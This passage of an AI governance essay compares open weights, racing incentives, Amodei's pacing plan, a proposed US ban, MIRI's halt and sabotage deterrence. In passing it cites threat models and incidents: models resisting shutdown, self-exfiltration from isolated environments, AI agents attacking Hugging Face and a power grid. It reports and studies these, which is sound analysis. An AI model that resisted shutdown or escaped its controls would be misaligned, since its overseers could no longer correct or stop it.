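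People who fear a dictator or an AI company's own leaders often favour publishing models instead. The coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe requires one project to be far ahead of everybody else. Published models shrink that lead and let courts, newspapers and opposition parties run capable AI that no official or executive can switch off. Under the June order, a hospital that relied on Fable 5 to find flaws in its software would have lost that protection overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. The order wouldn't have affected a hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience also favours openness, because defenders can use published models too.

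Publishing a model's weights doesn't distribute power equally, because anyone can download them but running thousands of copies of a large model takes a data centre. A government with many data centres can put a published model to far more use than a newspaper can. Openness therefore protects much better against a project whose power comes from having a better model than against one whose power comes from having more computers.

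Those who consider loss of control the main danger object to open weights for a different reason. Publishing the weights gives up part of what the European code means by control, because the developer can no longer modify the copies or shut them down. This hardly matters while each person can switch off their own copy, but it would matter a great deal if the model resisted being shut down, because somebody would have to find and stop every copy in the world.

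MIRI, though, thinks keeping the weights private would not save anyone, because the company that trained a superintelligence would lose control of it too. MIRI therefore cares more about who can train large models than about who can download existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2026) would cover any group of computers with more processing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. MIRI chose this limit to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. Under this rule, people could still run a small published model at home, but could not secretly train it into something far more capable.

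Openness can also change how carefully competing developers work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of two teams that know each other's strength, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, which is how much each team minds the other winning. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a published model helps the weaker team close half the gap, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. However, teams may also mind losing less if everybody will soon have the technology. If enmity halves as well, to 0.25, the safety level returns to 0.4. Openness therefore makes a race more dangerous only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

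Much of this argument concerns future models, because capable ones are already available. Mistral in France, Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China have all published model weights. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best published models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. No single government could end the practice, and only Meta, of these three companies, signed the White House accord.

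Each such release also weakens a European rule, because the code exempts a company from the security requirements for any model less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption makes sense for misuse, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model worse than a free one. It makes less sense for loss of control, because it also covers the isolated environments meant to stop a model from copying itself out, and a misaligned model that escapes adds to the danger even if a better one is available for download. Comparing capabilities could also be difficult, since a model may be worse than a published one at programming but better at biology.

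A regulator concerned about both dangers could require the most demanding tests before a company publishes a model's weights, including tests on a version with its refusals removed. A company can disable a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so a mistaken release is often reversible. If Anthropic had published their weights, the order to disable them could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic but not the use of existing copies.

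## Slowing development and reaching international agreement

People who disagree about the main danger from AI can often support the same safeguards, such as audits, licences and better security, but they find it much harder to agree on how fast AI should advance. In *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (2023), the AI safety researcher Siméon Campos argues that a responsible developer worried about misuse may have a reason to race, even though racing is one of the worst things it could do if the main danger is loss of control.

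### The cruel trade-off

Campos imagines a developer that worries mostly about misuse and thinks itself more ethical than its rivals. AGI would give whoever controls it enormous power over everyone else, so this developer wants to build it before a company or government with worse intentions does. Weaker systems might also let many people make bioweapons or launch massive cyberattacks, and the developer wants to have an AI that can stop them before that happens. Because users can get round a model's refusals, it would rather release only enough models along the way to pay for its research.

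Someone who fears loss of control and expects alignment to be hard sees the same hurry as dangerous, because a racing company has little time to find out what is going on inside its models. It also has strong incentives to fix problems with the easiest patch that works and to skimp on tests for deception. Campos also points out that a company can limit misuse by restricting access to a model, but it can't control accidents that way.

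A small calculation shows how the two fears lead to opposite decisions. Let *a* again be the chance of losing control and *m* the chance of catastrophic misuse if control holds. The total risk is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*. Suppose that racing doubles *a* but halves *m*, from 20% to 10%.

| Chance of losing control without racing | Total risk without racing | Total risk with racing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 19% |
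| 10% | 28% | 28% |
| 30% | 44% | 64% |

A developer that estimates *a* at 5% should race and one that estimates it at 30% should not, even if they agree completely about what racing does and neither is greedy or careless.

The case for racing also assumes that the developer will win and that its rivals won't speed up in response. It depends on the developer's opinion of its own ethics, and a company is a poor judge of that. Campos takes no side in the post, but he says in the comments that accidents worry him more. He thinks solving them would also solve misuse until somebody builds an aligned AGI, when misuse would become a major worry again.

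### Whether to call the race suicidal

One commenter on Campos's post thought the best way to stop developers was to convince them that everyone dies no matter who wins the race. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that this would work. He thinks much of the danger comes from situations where the chance of catastrophe is closer to 50% than to 100%, and reasonable people may put it at 10%. A developer who races adds only part of that danger, because a rival would probably take the same gamble anyway. The developer might therefore conclude that racing adds 0.03 percentage points to the chance of doom for every point it adds to its own share of the future.

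The enmity scale from Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why such a developer would carry on. If its enmity towards its rivals is *e*, an extra percentage point of the future raises its expected payoff by about 0.01*e*, and the added danger lowers it by about 0.0003. It gains by racing whenever *e* is above roughly 0.03, which means it would race even if it thought a rival's success was almost 97% as good as its own.

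The trade is much worse for everyone else. If the developer increased its share of the future by 30 percentage points this way, it would add 0.9 percentage points to the chance of doom. If doom means that all eight billion people die, that is an expected 72 million deaths, and most of the people at risk would get no share of the developer's gain.

Christiano would therefore rather address governments and the public. Persuading a racer that it is acting against its own interests requires showing that the chance of doom is far above 10%. But a 10% chance is easily enough to persuade the public that nobody should be allowed to take the gamble, and he thinks even 1% is probably enough. The commenter replied that Christiano had given odds of about 50/50 on a podcast, which seemed close enough to suicide. But a developer that believes those odds still sees an even chance of a large prize, so Christiano's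 objection holds for anyone less certain of doom than MIRI.

### Amodei's plan to pace development

Amodei once thought that slowing AI made little sense, because the models of 2023 could do so little by themselves that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

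His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
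3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

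By November, Amodei was asking for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use, or release. This partly answers Karpf, because an evaluator's warning could then have legal consequences.

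The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. A company that builds a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding.

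Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likes the idea but calculates that it would gain little time. If companies applied the wait to every improvement from January 2027, his group's model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two months later (the median estimate) and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later than it otherwise would. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued, it would delay those two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

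These predictions are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's most concrete measure, a 90-day wait, would gain only a few months of the year or two he hopes for. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from his fifth principle, under which he favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects disputes whenever officials decide whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. A cap would avoid some of those disputes, since officials can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's motives.

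### The proposed American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop much sooner. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligent system and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

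The summary defines superintelligence broadly. It includes what most researchers would call AGI: any system that can match human cognitive performance across many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. That wording would cover an obedient system in the hands of someone like Reeves, the director who uses secretly loyal AI in the imagined coup, so the bill addresses misuse as well as misalignment.

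A US ban on artificial superintelligence would stop every American company at once, so none would fall behind another. It could not stop a developer abroad, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

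### MIRI's proposed halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, make the strictest of these proposals in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development and deployment. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had good reason to be confident that they could continue safely.

Barnett and Scher accept that too few people now want a halt, so they ask governments to begin with an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if governments decide to do so. Building it would not commit them to using it. Barnett and Scher think people who doubt that AI will escape control should also want an Off Switch, because governments could use it against terrorists or to prevent the spread of dangerous systems.

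The three proposals differ in who must agree to them and in how others could check compliance.

| Proposal | Who must agree | How others could check compliance | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Companies first, then democratic governments, then authoritarian ones | Evaluators inside companies, and compulsory tests | Alignment may need more time than the plan gains |
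| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress and the President | A federal agency monitors American developers | Developers in other countries continue |
| MIRI's halt | Every country that could train frontier models | Inspectors monitor large groups of AI chips | Secret projects, existing models and abuse of the power to halt |

Stricter rules can be easier to check. To enforce a 90-day wait, inspectors need access to a company's daily work so they can tell which model did which research. Inspectors enforcing a halt mostly need to know whether large groups of chips are training anything. It is hard to imagine China letting American evaluators sit among Alibaba's engineers, or the United States letting Chinese evaluators into OpenAI, but counting chips in known data centres would reveal fewer secrets.

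### Keeping a lead, threatening sabotage or agreeing on limits

Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other strategies. In the *US National Project*, the American government takes charge of AI development, races ahead and tries to control AI worldwide. They base this scenario partly on Aschenbrenner's writing and partly on Amodei's. Under *Light-Touch*, companies continue much as they do now. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

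| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The preferred strategy depends on which risk a person cares about most. Someone who fears only terrorists would be satisfied with any strategy except Light-Touch, and might choose the national project because it doesn't require China's consent. Someone who fears loss of control would choose the halt. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship would reject the national project, but no strategy in the table makes that risk low.

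These ratings are the judgement of two people who already favoured a halt. They also follow mainly from the general descriptions of the strategies, so the "low" ratings apply to a halt that works. If one country trained a superintelligence in secret while the others kept to the agreement, the risks of losing control and of lasting domination would be high. The misuse rating also seems too low in one respect, since a halt on new models would not remove the capable ones people have already downloaded.

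Supporters of keeping a lead base much of their case on chips. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credits both American innovation and export controls for the democracies' large advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind America's. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites a Tencent executive who said that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. It also quotes the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as saying that bans on advanced chips, not money, were his company's problem. He said the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

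This is good evidence that export controls slow Chinese developers, but much weaker evidence that a lead of several months would let one country dominate another. Feith (2026) told the Senate that AI will drive economic growth and military affairs and that America must win the race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

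Bauschard's questions are difficult for anyone who wants to race but less so for someone who wants a lead in order to slow down. A lead of the second kind is useful even if it never becomes military domination, because it gives developers time for safety work before a rival catches up. But the government has to use the lead to slow down, and Feith's way of talking about the race makes that politically harder.

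### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different use of threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival nearing a dangerous advantage in AI would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by hacking its data centres. If every great power expects this, none gains by racing ahead, and AI advances slowly even without a treaty.

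Barnett and Scher explain that this works only if governments can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them before a rival gains a decisive advantage. Suppose a government needs three months to detect and confirm a sprint, and another month to sabotage it. If the rival needs a year to gain the advantage, the threat is credible. The threat is most needed during recursive self-improvement, but if AI researchers then make the rival's work five times faster, the rival needs less than two and a half months and the sabotage comes too late.

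The strategy also requires companies to guard their models well enough to keep out terrorists, but not so well that foreign spies can't watch and disrupt their work. A country that improved its security to prevent theft might look as though it was preparing to rush ahead in AI development. Someone who mainly fears misuse would want the best security possible and would object to this requirement.

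Threats of sabotage could also escalate into the kind of preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about, though the two researchers do not rule out carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation. Barnett and Scher think that if countries watch each other closely enough to make threats of sabotage credible, they might end up with something like an Off Switch, and that a formal agreement would then be safer than relying on threats.

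### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have taken some small steps. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

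Before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use their dialogue to share methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

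A hotline could be very useful in a crisis like the invented blackout. If an American company's agent shut down part of China's grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and help stop it, which might prevent a war that neither government wanted. But the company would first have to notice what its agent was doing and tell its government, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July.

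The hotline doesn't limit what either country may build, and an agreement on limits still seems distant. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call requires little of China until someone asks to inspect its data centres. The research group IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Engineers from both countries could develop and test inspection methods before their leaders agree to any limits, which would save time if a serious incident later changed the leaders' minds.

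### If authoritarian states carried on

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. About a week earlier, he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

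Amodei argues that democracies are in a position to adopt milder measures. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills to that end and wants to keep export controls in place while the two governments talk.

Lifland thinks this works only if making AI safe takes little time. If the American lead were eight months, for example, compulsory waits that delayed American developers by five months would leave a lead of three, as long as China did not speed up. A two-year slowdown that China didn't join would leave the United States 16 months behind. Lifland expects developers to need many years before they can be confident of aligning a superintelligence, and no plausible lead is that long. Whether the United States needs China's agreement therefore depends largely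 on how hard alignment is.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, because it doesn't ask the United States to hold back forever on trust. It also fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final game, in which a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. An expensive pause would probably raise Beijing's estimate more than a speech would.

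The weak point is the time lost if the negotiations fail. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be about as bad as losing control of AI would consider even a few months too much time to lose. Someone who shares MIRI's view would accept the delay, because they expect whoever wins the race to lose control too. But China's leaders would hold back for that reason only if they believed it, and Christiano's doubts about persuading companies apply to governments too. A halt can't depend on everyone sharing MIRI's pessimism, so it needs inspections and penalties.

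Export controls complicate the negotiations. They slow a country that refuses to cooperate, and Washington could offer to ease them in return for inspections. But Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept limits that preserve America's advantage in chips. Barnett and Scher mention sharing the benefits of AI as a possible way to make an agreement more attractive.

### If verification failed

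A country could sign an agreement and then train a powerful system in secret. Inspectors have an advantage for now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They also have more than one chance to find a secret project. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, independent of other months, they have a 92% chance of finding a project that takes two years, but only a 47% chance of finding one that takes six months. An agreement therefore doesn't need perfect inspectors if secret projects take long enough to complete.

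Better training methods would make cheating on a halt faster and easier to hide. If a dangerous system needs 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips today and researchers halve that number every year, about 16 would be enough after ten years. That is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and a halt might have to last for decades. Barnett and Scher list these trends among the problems researchers still have to solve, along with protecting secret training methods and finding controls other than chips.

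The risk of cheating is a stronger argument against a permanent halt than against a slowdown of a few years. Over a short period, chips remain a good target for inspectors, and a cheat starts with little advantage. Verification is also easier if the agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, because inspectors have to catch only a small number of very large projects. They would have a much harder time finding a terrorist who was misusing a small model, so even a well-verified treaty would leave most of the work of preventing such misuse to ordinary policing and biosecurity.

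### If someone captured the power to halt

An authority that can stop any AI project in the world would attract people who want power. It could block its opponents' projects and let its allies continue theirs. People who fear an AI-assisted coup have good reason to ask who would run such an authority, and the same worry applies to a national agency that can stop a company from training a model.

Barnett and Scher admit that authoritarians might abuse an Off Switch, but they think careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the danger. Amodei wants a clear administrative process for blocking models so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions like those they made in June. Leaving the decision to the companies raises a similar problem, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to entrusting Amodei himself with so much power.

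The power to stop AI projects is also less useful to a would-be dictator than the power to build them. An official who captured an inspection agency could harass rivals but would not gain an army of obedient AI systems. The director of a national project would already have one, which is a good reason to consider a national project more dangerous than a halt. A halt loses this advantage if a government exempts its own military laboratories. The advantage could also disappear when the halt ends, since Barnett and Scher suggest that a single joint international project might then continue the work, and whoever controlled that project would control the most capable AI in the world.
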